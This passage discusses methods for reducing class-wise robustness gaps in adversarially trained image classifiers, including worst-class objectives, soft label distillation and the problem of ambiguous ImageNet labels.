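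For a given network, the inner step puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss. The outer step then improves the network on that class until another class has the highest loss. Class optimal distribution adversarial training, proposed in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), builds on this kind of objective. Anti-bias soft label distillation instead trains a network to copy a teacher network's probabilities, after making them more concentrated for hard classes and more spread out for easy ones.

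Because some ImageNet labels are ambiguous, a worst-class objective could keep putting weight on near-duplicate classes, such as the two maillots, that more training can hardly improve. This would take weight away from classes that would benefit. Researchers would have to correct the labels before using such an objective.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from datasets of small images with few classes, such as CIFAR-10. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) is more relevant here because it uses ImageNet-X. Its method adds information to the training labels instead of reweighting the classes. No published study seems to show how any of these methods changes an adversarially trained ResNet-50's error on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
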